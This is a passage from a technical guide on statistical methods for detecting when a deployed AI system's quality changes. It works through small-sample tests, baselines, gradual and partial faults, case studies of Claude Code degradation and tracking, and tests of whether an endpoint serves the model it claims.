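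An operator who controls the updates can avoid much of this modelling by randomising when each version runs. In the simulations in *Type I error rates and power of two randomization test procedures*, the degree of autocorrelation explained almost none of the variation in false alarm rates when the test used the random assignment. Running both versions every day also removes differences between days from the comparison, but according to *Disentangling personalized treatment effects from "time-of-the-day" confounding in mobile health studies*, an ordinary t-test that ignores this pairing is too conservative when the autocorrelation is positive. The operator should therefore analyse the daily differences between the versions, and randomise which runs first so that a daily cycle does not favour either.

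## Short series and small samples

A series of daily pass rates has two sample sizes, the number of days and the number of tasks run each day. The constructed series has 16 days and 50 tasks a day. Adding tasks makes each day's figure more precise, but estimating how much the system varies from day to day requires more days.

### Too few days for a permutation test

A permutation test compares the observed result with the results from every way of dividing the same days between the baseline and later phases. With three days in each phase, there are only 20 ways. If all three later days are worse than all three baseline days, the one-sided p-value is 5% (1/20) and the two-sided p-value is 10%. These are the smallest p-values possible, so a two-sided test at the 5% level can never detect a change, even if the pass rate falls from 58% to zero and each day's figure comes from 10,000 tasks.

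With four days per phase, there are 70 ways to divide the eight days between the phases, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. Reaching it requires that the values in the two phases don't overlap. If the metric falls but a single later day is higher than a single baseline day, the p-value doubles to 5.7%.

| Baseline days | Later days | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
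|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 22% |
| 8 | 2 | 45 | 4.4% |
| 8 | 3 | 165 | 1.2% |
| 39 | 1 | 40 | 5% |

An operator with eight baseline days therefore has to wait at least two days after an update before this kind of test can give a significant result. The operator would need 39 baseline days to get one from a single bad day.

With only three observations on each side of a change, a t-test can give a much smaller p-value than a permutation test. Suppose the daily pass rate is 58%, 57% and 59% before an update and 40%, 41% and 39% after it. The t-test gives a p-value below 0.01%, while the permutation test gives 10%, the lowest two-sided value possible with samples this small. The t-test's smaller p-value depends on the assumption that the daily values follow a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check this. The t-test also estimates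 the spread from very little data. With three observations, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it.

Eight observations are better but still leave the standard deviation uncertain. In the constructed series, the baseline standard deviation is 3.69 points. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, that estimate is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.4 to 7.5 points. The lower limit of a three-standard-deviation Shewhart chart could then be anywhere from 34% to 49%.

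If the constructed series included only the three days on either side of the step, it would provide almost no evidence of the step. The scores are 50, 58 and 56 before and 54, 50 and 52 after, so the mean falls by 2.7 points. Of the 20 ways to divide the six scores into before and after groups of three, 5 give a fall at least as large, so the one-sided p-value is 25%.

Coarse p-values can also make a test stricter than the analyst intended. *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB* simulated a treatment that started at different times for different participants. With two participants, the false alarm rate was 1% instead of the intended 5%, which leaves little power to detect a real change. With three or more, the rate was close to 5%.

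### Simulations of short phases

Single-case researchers often work with phases this short. *Exploring the utility of robots as distractors during a delay-of-gratification task* recorded how long preschool children could wait for a reward, with three sessions in each condition. Each child's NAP is therefore based on nine comparisons. If nothing changes and there are no ties, a child has a 5% chance of reaching the maximum of 1 and a 20% chance of reaching at least 0.78. One child's NAP is weak evidence on its own, though a consistent pattern across many children could be convincing.

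Simulations with 3 to 10 observations in each phase compared measures by their false alarm rates and power. Tau and two distance-based measures, a standardised mean difference and a ratio of distances, gave the most accurate decisions. PND and most other overlap measures did worse. The resulting advice is to use Tau to decide whether there was an effect and a distance-based measure to estimate its size. This makes sense because Tau stops rising once the phases no longer overlap, even if they move further apart.

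Counting orderings shows that the false-alarm rate of a fixed PND cutoff depends on phase length. An analyst might declare a change whenever PND is at least 50%, the level below which a treatment is usually considered ineffective. If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm 20% of the time with three days per phase, 8% with five, 4% with eight and 2% with ten. The cutoff is far too lenient for short phases and stricter than necessary for longer ones. A test based on Tau adjusts for phase length.

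However, no choice of measure makes up for having too few days. With three days per phase and normally distributed daily values, a one-sided rank test at the 5% level has about 44% power to detect a fall of 1.5 standard deviations, roughly the size of the step in the constructed series. With eight days per phase, even a two-sided t-test has about 80% power.

An operator who cannot wait for more days of data may be able to collect data from more systems instead. *How Many Tiers Do We Need?* simulated designs in which several series receive the treatment at different times. It analysed them with the dual-criteria method, which extends the baseline's mean and trend lines through the later phase and counts the observations beyond both. For a single series, the false alarm rate was 8% and the power was 80%. With three series, requiring a clear change in at least two kept the rates of false alarms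 and missed effects acceptable. Requiring a clear change in all three, a common rule in single-case research, missed more than 40% of real effects.

The gain is large if the series are independent. With the single-series rates above, requiring an alarm in at least two of three series would give a false alarm rate of about 2% and a power of about 90%. An operator with three separate deployments could update them a week apart and apply the same rule. But these rates would not hold if a fault in a shared service could affect all three deployments at once.

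### How many trials a small fall requires

The formula for comparing two pass rates shows how much data a modest decline takes. For a fall from 58% to 54%, with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level,

n = 7.84 × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

trials in each period. At 50 tasks a day, that is 48 days before the change and 48 days after it.

A company that tests its own product can run into the same problem. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal tests missed the harness faults that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, partly because the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from changes to the prompt. If that means a drop from 57% to 54%, the formula gives a requirement of about 4,300 independent trials per version. More trials would not have caught every fault, because one appeared only in stale sessions and staff were using different builds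 from the public.

Splitting results by task makes the samples smaller still. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested whether coding agents do worse when the code in a task is rewritten without changing what it does, with a 95% interval for each combination of task and agent. The interval excluded zero in 7 of 224 combinations on one benchmark and 7 of 208 on another. If the rewriting had no effect, intervals with exactly 95% coverage would exclude zero by chance in about 11 and 10 combinations, respectively.

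The overall direction is more informative. Performance fell in 65 combinations and rose in 35 on the first benchmark, and fell in 79 and rose in 44 on the second. If the combinations were independent and there were no real effect, splits this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The combinations are not independent, because the same tasks recur with different agents, so the evidence is weaker. It still supports a general decline much better than a decline on any particular task.

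### Two p-values for the same fall

In the constructed series, two tests of the same results give apparently contradictory answers. The system passed 227 of 400 tasks in the first eight days and 208 of 400 in the next eight. An ordinary test of these two proportions gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the difference, a z of 1.35 and a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant. The rank test on the daily scores gives a p-value of about 0.02, which an analyst would report as a clear change.

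The two tests assume different amounts of noise. The test of proportions treats the 800 results as independent trials with the same chance of success within each phase, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points in daily scores. The actual standard deviation within the phases is 3.2 points. If the test's assumptions were correct, daily scores would be this steady less than 0.1% of the time, so the assumptions are wrong here. An analyst can make this check on any metric with several days of data.

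The scores are steadier because the tasks repeat, so they contain prediction noise but not the data noise that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang relates the two through the law of total variance. If task i has a chance p<sub>i</sub> of passing and the average chance is p̄, then for N tasks

p̄(1 − p̄)/N = average of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)/N + variance of p<sub>i</sub>/N.

The left side is the formula for a proportion. The first term on the right is prediction noise and the second is data noise. If only 13 of the 50 tasks vary, as in the earlier illustration, the standard deviations are 3.6 points for prediction noise and 6.0 points for data noise. Their squares add up to the square of 7.0.

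Real results can be even more lopsided. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports how often models solved 60 programming tasks in Python. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 36.1% per run, with a 95% interval from 24% to 48%, and solved 36.7% of the tasks at least once in three runs. These figures imply that it solved 22 tasks in two runs and 21 in the other. The score hardly changed between runs, yet the interval is 24 points wide because a different set of 60 tasks could have been much easier or harder. On 60 Go programming tasks, the same model solved 15 at least once but averaged nine per run, so prediction noise was also considerable there.

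The right p-value depends on the claim. If the operator wants to know whether the system got worse *on these 50 tasks*, the noise should be estimated from the variation in daily scores. The fall is then 4.75 points, with a standard error of 1.6 and a 95% interval from 1.3 to 8.2 points, provided the days are independent. The test of proportions is too cautious here because it counts differences between tasks as noise, even though both phases used the same tasks.

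The standard error is larger for a claim about other tasks, and how much larger depends on which tasks caused the fall. Suppose the 13 variable tasks all became slightly harder for the system. The standard error for tasks of the same kind would then be about 2.0 points, and the fall would still be significant. If instead two or three tasks went from always passing to always failing, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. The fall would no longer be significant, since another 50 tasks might have contained none like them. An operator cannot distinguish these cases using daily totals alone, and so should keep the result of every task. Wang similarly recommends comparing versions question by question, because this removes differences in difficulty that both versions share.

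Running more days does not solve this. After a year of daily tests on the same 50 tasks, the operator would know the system's average on those tasks very precisely. But that figure would still have a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate of the system's average on all tasks of that kind.

Using a fixed set of tasks makes change much easier to detect. The requirement of 2,400 trials per period assumes a new task for every trial. With the same 50 tasks each day and a daily standard deviation of 3.6 points, detecting a fall of 4 points with 80% power takes about 13 days per period, or 650 trials.

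### The baseline is an estimate too

Analysts often compare new data with a baseline as if they knew the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from as many trials as the new data, the variance of the difference is twice what they assume, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 17%. If the baseline has four times as many trials as the new data, the rate is 8%, and with ten times as many it is about 6%.

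In continuous monitoring, an error in the estimated baseline does not average out, because every new day is compared with the same mistaken level. In the constructed series, the mean of the eight baseline days has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the baseline is 1.3 points too high, the average time between false alarms for the CUSUM tuned to the true fall drops from about 900 days to about 95. If it is 1.3 points too low, false alarms become very rare, but the average delay in detecting a fall of 4.75 points rises from about 7 days to 12.

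Choosing the baseline after seeing the scores adds a bias. If the operator chooses a record-breaking week, scores will probably fall afterwards even if nothing changes. The operator can avoid this by fixing the baseline period in advance and collecting data until the baseline's error is small compared with the falls that matter.

### Marginlab's tracker of Claude Code

A public tracker run by the company Marginlab shows how these problems combine in practice. Each day, Marginlab has Claude Code attempt 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company is independent of the model developers and built the tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 account of faults in its serving software. Marginlab runs Claude Code through the ordinary command-line interface, so the results reflect changes in the harness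 as well as the model.

In late January 2026, the tracker reported that the pass rate had fallen from 58% to 54% over the past month, a statistically significant drop based on 655 runs. According to Marginlab's description of its method, quoted in a Hacker News discussion that the site frontpage reproduces, it treats each task as a yes-or-no trial and calculates 95% intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates. It reports a significant difference over any of the three periods, so a false positive is more likely than if it tested only one.

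One commenter objected that Marginlab seemed to count the uncertainty of only one of the two rates. The published thresholds support this. For a single day of 50 tasks, the tracker required a change of 14 points. The formula gives 13.7 points if the baseline of 58% is exact, and 19.3 if it rests on another 50 runs. Later thresholds for the tracker show the same pattern. The last two columns below assume independent runs, a pass rate near 57% and a baseline with as many runs as the new period:

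| Runs | Marginlab's threshold | Threshold with an uncertain baseline | Fall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.8 points | 19.4 points | 28 points |
| 350 (a week) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 3.7 points | 5.2 points |

Whether January's fall is statistically significant depends on how the 58% baseline is treated. If 58% is exact, the standard error is 1.9 points, z is about 2.1 and the p-value is 0.04. If 58% also comes from 655 runs, the standard error is 2.7 points, z is about 1.5 and the p-value is 0.14. For the fall to be significant, the baseline would have had to come from about 6,500 runs, or 130 days of testing. Another commenter noted that the graph began only on 8 January and asked whether that had been an unusually high point.

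Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark, made the broader criticism in the same discussion that with 50 tasks and one run a day, much of the movement could be noise. Press would use 300 tasks, run them five or ten times a day and average the scores. In the 50-task example above, ten runs a day would cut the prediction noise from 3.6 to 1.1 points but leave the data noise at 6.0. Using 300 similar tasks would cut the data noise to about 2.5 points.

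The obstacle to Press's proposal is its cost. A daily run of 50 tasks would cost roughly $100 to $150 at API prices, and the proposal would cost at least 30 times as much. Marginlab's developers agree that the daily intervals are too wide to be very useful and consider the weekly figures more sensitive.

Press also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Others replied that a tracker ought to measure that variation, since users experience it too. Both positions are reasonable, because overload is noise to someone who wants to know whether Anthropic changed the model but matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the tool next week.

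January's fall may still have been real, because Marginlab's method has a second flaw that works in the opposite direction from the baseline problem. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks every day, the formula for independent trials overstates the noise. At 50 a day, 655 runs are about 13 days of testing. If those tasks were as steady as the ones in the constructed series, and the baseline also covered 13 days, z would be about 2.8, enough to declare a change on those tasks. Autocorrelation would bring z back down. Comparing the two periods using the actual spread of Marginlab's daily scores, instead of a spread derived from the number of tasks, would settle the matter.

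Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a harness problem on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. Thariq gave no figure for its effect on performance. The problem is unlikely to account for the whole decline, because it lasted only two or three days. To lower the average of 655 runs by four points, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by about 17 to 26 points.

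## Sudden, gradual and partial changes

A comparison of averages works best when a metric moves to a new level and stays there. A method designed to detect one form of change can miss or misdescribe another. A brief fault, like the one in Claude Code in January, hardly shows in a monthly average.

| Change | What happens | Methods that look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The metric moves to a new level between two observations and stays there | Single-change search, PELT, CUSUM |
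| Ramp (gradual change) | The metric drifts over many observations | Segmented regression, change-in-slope methods |
| Temporary | The metric moves and then returns | Shewhart charts for single days, CAPA for longer stretches |
| Partial | Only some requests get worse, so the overall metric moves less than theirs | Comparisons between groups of requests |

A partial change can also be sudden, gradual or temporary. Suppose a provider moves another 5% of its traffic each day to a new version whose pass rate is 10 percentage points lower. The change is sudden for each 5% of traffic, but the overall pass rate falls gradually, by 0.5 points a day for 20 days.

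### What a step detector does with a ramp

If the pass rate in this example stays at 57% for 20 days before the rollout and then falls to 47% over the next 20, the single-change search places a step after day 27, a week after the rollout began, even with no noise in the data. The search also estimates the fall at 6.5 points instead of 10, because it averages over days when the rollout was incomplete.

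A longer decline can produce several false steps. Suppose a metric falls by 0.2 points a day for 100 days, and the analyst uses the penalty 2σ² ln n with σ set to 3.2 points, the noise level within the phases of the constructed series. Without noise, the best segmentation has three steps, after days 25, 50 and 75. Each is a drop of 5 points, about the size of the real step in the constructed series. Noise would move these steps and might add or remove one, but the result would still look like a few separate faults instead of one continuing decline.

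Live alarms for a gradual change come late because the change is small at first. The CUSUM tuned to the constructed series would take 24 days to flag a fall of 0.2 points a day in noise-free data, compared with seven days for a sudden fall of 4.75 points.

Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, found a similar staircase in annual temperatures in central England from 1659 to 2020. Using a model that allowed only steps, they found seven changes, with the last three levels rising in succession as the climate warmed. When they also allowed trends, they found three changes, the last in 1988, when warming became faster.

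The usual criteria for choosing between models may not prevent this mistake. Shi and colleagues simulated 500 series with a steady trend and noise similar to that in the temperature record. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each extra parameter, selected the correct trend model for only 18% of them. When the trend is weak, a few steps can fit the data almost as well as a line. Shi and colleagues recommend including a trend in the model whenever there is reason to suspect one.

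Metrics can also fluctuate without a consistent trend. According to *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, standard methods can then report far too many changes, because they assume a constant level between abrupt changes. The paper's method lets the level move a little each day. It penalises small movements in proportion to their square and large ones by a fixed amount, and counts only the large ones as changes. This avoids many false detections, but it can also treat a slow decline as ordinary fluctuation.

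Dating a gradual change is difficult even with a lot of data. Song, Banerjee and Kosorok (2014) show in *Asymptotics for change-point models under varying degrees of mis-specification* that taking 1,000 times as many observations within the same period makes the typical error in the estimated date about 1,000 times smaller if the change is a true step, but only ten times smaller if it is smooth. However, a steep ramp is indistinguishable from a step in a small sample, so treating a rollout that takes a few hours as a step does little harm when analysing a daily metric.

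For a gradual change, the most useful date is usually when it began. Vogt and Dette (2013), in *Detecting gradual changes in locally stationary processes*, estimate this date by measuring how much the metric has varied up to each point in time and finding where this measure first rises clearly above zero. The more gently the change begins, the harder it is to date. Their method limits the chance of dating the change too early, so its errors tend to be too late. An operator should therefore also check update log entries from before the estimated date.

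### Segmented regression

When the date of an update is known, *segmented regression* can separate a sudden change from a trend. It fits one straight line before the update and another after it. Researchers in public health often use it to evaluate new policies, in a design called an *interrupted time series*. The model is

Y<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>t + β<sub>2</sub>X<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)X<sub>t</sub> + noise,

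where Y<sub>t</sub> is the metric on day t, t<sub>0</sub> is the first day after the update, and X<sub>t</sub> is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. β<sub>1</sub> is the slope before the update, β<sub>2</sub> is the sudden change in level and β<sub>3</sub> is the change in slope. Some versions use tX<sub>t</sub> in the last term. β<sub>2</sub> is then the gap between the two lines at day 0, which can be very different from the gap at the update. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* therefore recommends measuring time from the intervention.

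For the system that passes one fewer task each day, the model correctly estimates a slope of −2 points a day and no change in level or slope after day 8.

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) recommends deciding before the analysis what kind of change to expect, instead of choosing the best fit afterwards. Its example is Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Earlier evidence suggested that the immediate heart risks of passive smoking disappear quickly, so the model included a change in level but not in slope. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%.

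An AI operator can use the same reasoning. A new system prompt should change a metric's level at once, while an assistant's memory slowly filling with outdated notes should change the slope. If a rollout takes 20 days, the operator can model those days as a ramp.

Separating a sudden change in level from a change in trend takes much more data than detecting a change in the mean. In the constructed series, the mean falls by a statistically significant 4.75 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Segmented regression on the same data estimates a sudden fall of 3.5 points, which is not significant. Its standard error is 3.5, and its 95% interval runs from a fall of 11.0 points to a rise of 4.1. The change in slope could be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.8 points a day.

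The standard error doubles because a fitted line is least precise at its ends, and the change in level is the gap between the end of one line and the start of the next. Recovering the original precision would take about four times as many days. If the analyst has good reason to believe there is no trend, the simple comparison is better.

*Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (Beard, Brown and Shahab, 2025) uses simulations to estimate how large a change must be for an interrupted time series analysis to detect it. The table shows the smallest changes tested that gave at least 80% power, with the intervention halfway through the series and an autocorrelation of 0.5. Changes are measured in standard deviations of the new noise added at each observation. The last column is the change in slope multiplied by the number of observations after the intervention.

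| Observations | Step | Change in slope per observation | Total change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 2 |

A gradual change has to reach roughly three to four times the size of a step by the end of the series to have the same chance of detection. This is partly because only the simulations of gradual change included estimating a baseline trend. The figures for 40 observations are probably too optimistic, because the test detected a step of only 0.1 in 17% of simulations, which suggests that it raises too many false alarms in series that short.

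A longer series does not help detect a change that lasts for one observation, because only that observation contains information about it. At every series length, the change had to have a size of about 2.5 to be detected with 80% power. Running more tasks that day would help. Autocorrelation makes steps and trends harder to detect, but it makes a one-day change easier to distinguish from neighbouring observations.

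*A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) found that series with only 10 time points gave unreliable results. Changes in slope were easier to detect when the intervention came halfway through the series than when it came a third or two thirds of the way through. An operator who wants an answer soon after an update has few observations from after it, so a change in slope is hard to detect.

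### Searching for a change in slope

If the date is unknown, the analyst can search for the points where the slope changes. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) presents CPOP, which fits connected straight lines and adds a penalty for each bend. One example in the paper is a bacterium that alternates between resting and rotating at a steady speed. A step model breaks each rotation into several short rests, while CPOP can describe it with a single sloping line.

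Binary segmentation does not work for this problem because, when a series has several bends, the method can place its first estimate midway between two of them and cannot correct it later. PELT's shortcut also fails, because each line must begin where the previous one ended, so the segments are not independent. CPOP solves this by tracking the best fit for every possible height of the line at each point. It can analyse more than 10,000 observations with over 100 bends in a few minutes, which is fast enough for most daily or hourly metrics.

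CPOP fits lines that have to meet, so it would have to represent a sudden drop as a short, steep slope. *Multiple Testing of Local Extrema for Detection of Structural Breaks* (He, Cheng and Zhao, 2023) describes a method that distinguishes bends from jumps and controls the false discovery rate, but it proves this control only for very long series. Few methods can find steps on top of a steady trend. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) includes only three methods in its simulations of this case, because the others it examined cannot fit such a model.

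### Fixed and moving baselines

A live monitor also needs a rule for choosing its baseline from past data. The baseline can be *fixed*, always covering the same period, or *moving*, covering the most recent observations, such as the previous 20 days.

Suppose a metric falls by 0.2 points a day, and a monitor compares each day's value with the mean of the previous 20 days. Those days are on average 10.5 days old, so once the decline has lasted 20 days, each new value is 10.5 × 0.2 = 2.1 points below the mean. After 100 days, the metric has fallen by 20 points, but the gap is still 2.1 points, which would usually look like noise in the constructed series.

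A moving baseline reveals a step change only temporarily. After a sudden fall of 4.75 points, the gap between the metric and the baseline shrinks as new days enter the baseline. It is half as large on the eleventh day and disappears on the twenty-first, even if the system has not recovered.

A fixed baseline shows the full size of a decline, but it also flags legitimate changes. If a better prompt raises the pass rate from 57% to 62%, the monitor may keep reporting a change until someone resets the baseline. If nobody does, a later fall back to 57% will look normal.

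*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this trade-off in simulated groups of AI agents. Five agents asked one another questions from a set of 50, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. On those ten, the accuracy of agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20%, while agents that kept updating what they knew did much better.

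Helm and colleagues then monitored a number summarising how the updating agents responded as a group. The agents' ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms with a fixed baseline, but the number mostly stayed within its limits when they used a moving baseline of 200 time steps. However, they prove that a moving baseline stops detecting a lasting shift once all the data in it come from after the shift. The same is true of a CUSUM with a moving baseline. They also show that a moving baseline can miss a deliberate change if it happens slowly enough.

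The simulations used simple agents with one underlying model, and the proof assumes independent observations, although the simulated observations were not independent. The problem does not depend on these details, because if a monitor uses recent behaviour as its baseline, any lasting change will eventually become part of that baseline.

One compromise is to leave a gap between the baseline and the present. If the metric falls by 0.2 points a day and the 20-day baseline ended 60 days ago, the difference is 13.9 points instead of 2.1. A step still enters the baseline completely in the end, but this takes about 80 days instead of 20. Another compromise is to keep a fixed baseline and reset it only when someone has examined a change and accepted it. This takes more work, but a decline cannot become part of the baseline without anyone noticing.

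### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

The faults that degraded Claude in 2025 show how hard it can be to detect partial changes. Anthropic found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic introduced a fix on 4 September and finished applying it across all platforms on 18 September.

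The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on some servers. It occasionally made very unlikely words or characters probable, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain obvious errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the configuration change.

The third problem came from new code for choosing the next word, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August. The code exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the company's chips, and the system sometimes discarded the most probable next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The company reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and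 for Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the faults:

- Its evaluations were noisy and missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong.
- Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the reports looked like random variation.
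- The company had no clear way to connect user reports to recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

The share of affected requests is also a poor measure of how many users had problems. About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during the first fault had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a user who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one such error if the requests are independent. But later requests in an exchange usually went to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

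Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which may detect the second fault better than an overall quality score because such characters are rare in normal answers.

### How unaffected requests dilute a fault

If a fault affects a share q of requests and lowers their pass rate by d, the overall pass rate falls by q × d. Anthropic did not publish d. If d was 30 points, the first fault would have lowered the overall rate by 0.24 points when it affected 0.8% of requests and by 4.8 points when it affected 16%.

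For pass rates near 50%, the formula for comparing two rates simplifies to

n = 3.92 / (q × d)²

graded requests in each period, for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. This gives about 680,000 requests for the early stage of the fault and 1,700 for the worst hour. A fault that affects 20 times as many requests takes only a four-hundredth as much data to detect. But the 1,700 requests would all have to come from that one hour, since the share was lower at other times.

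A daily test on a fixed set of tasks is less noisy, but still far too noisy to detect a small fall quickly. With 50 tasks a day and a daily standard deviation of 3.6 points, detecting a fall of 0.24 points would take about 3,500 days in each period, while detecting a fall of 4.8 points would take nine days. The test might also miss the fault entirely if all its requests went to healthy servers.

### Splitting the metric

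An operator can avoid the dilution by calculating the metric separately for each server, product or group of users. The difference between the faulty and healthy servers is then the full 30 points, and detecting it takes only about 44 graded requests from each group. The operator needs to record which server handled each request and compare requests of similar difficulty.

Splitting by version also makes a staged rollout much easier to monitor. In the earlier example, the rate for requests on the new version is already 10 points lower on the first day, while the overall rate has fallen by only half a point.

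Splitting traffic into groups helps only if it separates affected requests from unaffected ones. Suppose an operator divides traffic into ten equal groups and a fault affects only one of them. The metric falls ten times as far in that group as it does overall, so detecting the fall takes a hundredth as many requests from the group as it would from unsplit traffic, or a tenth as much total traffic. If the fault affects all ten groups equally, each group shows the same small fall as the whole but has only a tenth of the data.

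In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024), Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues created artificial data in which a change affected only one randomly chosen subgroup. They found that common detection methods can miss such a change when the subgroup is small. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes DriftInspector, a method that monitors subgroups to find both local changes and changes that affect all the data.

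Splitting the data produces more false alarms. With five servers, four products and ten user groups, there are 200 combinations. If nothing has changed, testing each at the 5% level gives about ten false alarms on average. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests prevents most of them, but each combination then needs about 2.6 times as much data for the same power. With only ten groups, each needs 1.7 times as much, so the split in the earlier example would still reduce the total traffic needed to about a sixth.

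It is therefore better to choose a few splits in advance, based on how faults are likely to spread. Servers and software versions are good candidates, because a fault in either usually affects only some of them. An operator can still explore finer splits after an alarm, but should check any pattern on new requests, since some combination will look bad by chance.

Splitting a metric by user group can also reveal that an apparent decline is only a change in who uses the system. Suppose the system passes 70% of tasks from one group and 40% from another. If the second group's share of tasks grows from 40% to 50%, the overall pass rate falls from 58% to 55%, although neither group's pass rate has changed.

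## Testing whether a model's output distribution has changed

A fixed set of test prompts rules out a change in users as the explanation for a decline, but a pass rate still reduces every answer to a pass or a fail. The analyst can instead compare the answers themselves, by sending the same prompts at two different times with the same settings and testing whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution. This needs no grading and can detect changes in wording or length that don't affect the pass rate, including changes that nobody would mind.

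### The permutation test

Most of these methods use the permutation test described for daily scores, but shuffle the answers to each prompt instead of the days. The p-value is the share of random splits in which the two groups of answers are at least as far apart as the original samples.

Suppose a model asked to name a colour answers "blue" in 8 of 10 responses one week and in 3 of 10 the next. If these 20 answers were split at random into two groups of ten, the number of "blue" answers in the two groups would differ by five or more 7% of the time, so the change is not significant at the 5% level. If the counts were 16 of 20 and 6 of 20, only 0.4% of random splits into two equal groups would give a difference of ten or more.

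Collecting 40 answers takes minutes, rather than the 40 days needed for 40 daily scores. However, the test treats the answers as independent. Answers collected within a few minutes may come from the same servers under the same load, so a difference the test detects can be due to when the answers were collected rather than a change in version. Spreading the requests over a day or more reduces this risk.

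### Comparing whole responses

Two long answers are almost never identical, even when they come from the same model, so the analyst needs a measure of how similar they are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). If k is the similarity of two responses to the same prompt, then

MMD = average k within sample 1 + average k within sample 2 − 2 × average k between the samples.

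When both samples come from the same distribution, responses are about as similar across the two samples as within each one, so the MMD is close to zero. To compute the similarity k between two responses, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same character or the same token (a word or piece of a word). This method is crude because one extra word at the start of a response shifts everything after it, but it worked better with small samples than the more elaborate measures they tried.

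In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five Llama and Mistral models. Some versions were *quantised*, with weights stored less precisely to save computing. Others had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable. The test had much less power against the mildest alteration, which was using 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit.

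Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than a dollar. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, so the choice between those two does not explain the result. One Perplexity endpoint's outputs differed from those of the Llama model it was supposed to serve about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

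The distance between two endpoints' output distributions is a poor measure of how much they differ in quality. On programming tasks, it accounted for only 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between endpoints. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints failed nearly every task, but in different ways.

Restricting the possible answers makes the comparison simpler. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit resellers that may secretly substitute a cheaper model. They use five prompts that call for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and send each one 50 times. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the answer frequencies with those stored from the genuine model. They then combine the five p-values by averaging tan[π(½ − p)], which is very large when p is close to zero, so one very small p-value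 is enough to make the combined p-value small. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to 0.005.

Miao and colleagues replaced each of 16 recent models with each of the others. They varied the number of requests for four of the models, and on those four the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost $0.003 to $0.048. Replacing the whole model is a large change, so these figures do not show how well the test detects a small update. The test also rejected some endpoints that served the right model with altered settings.

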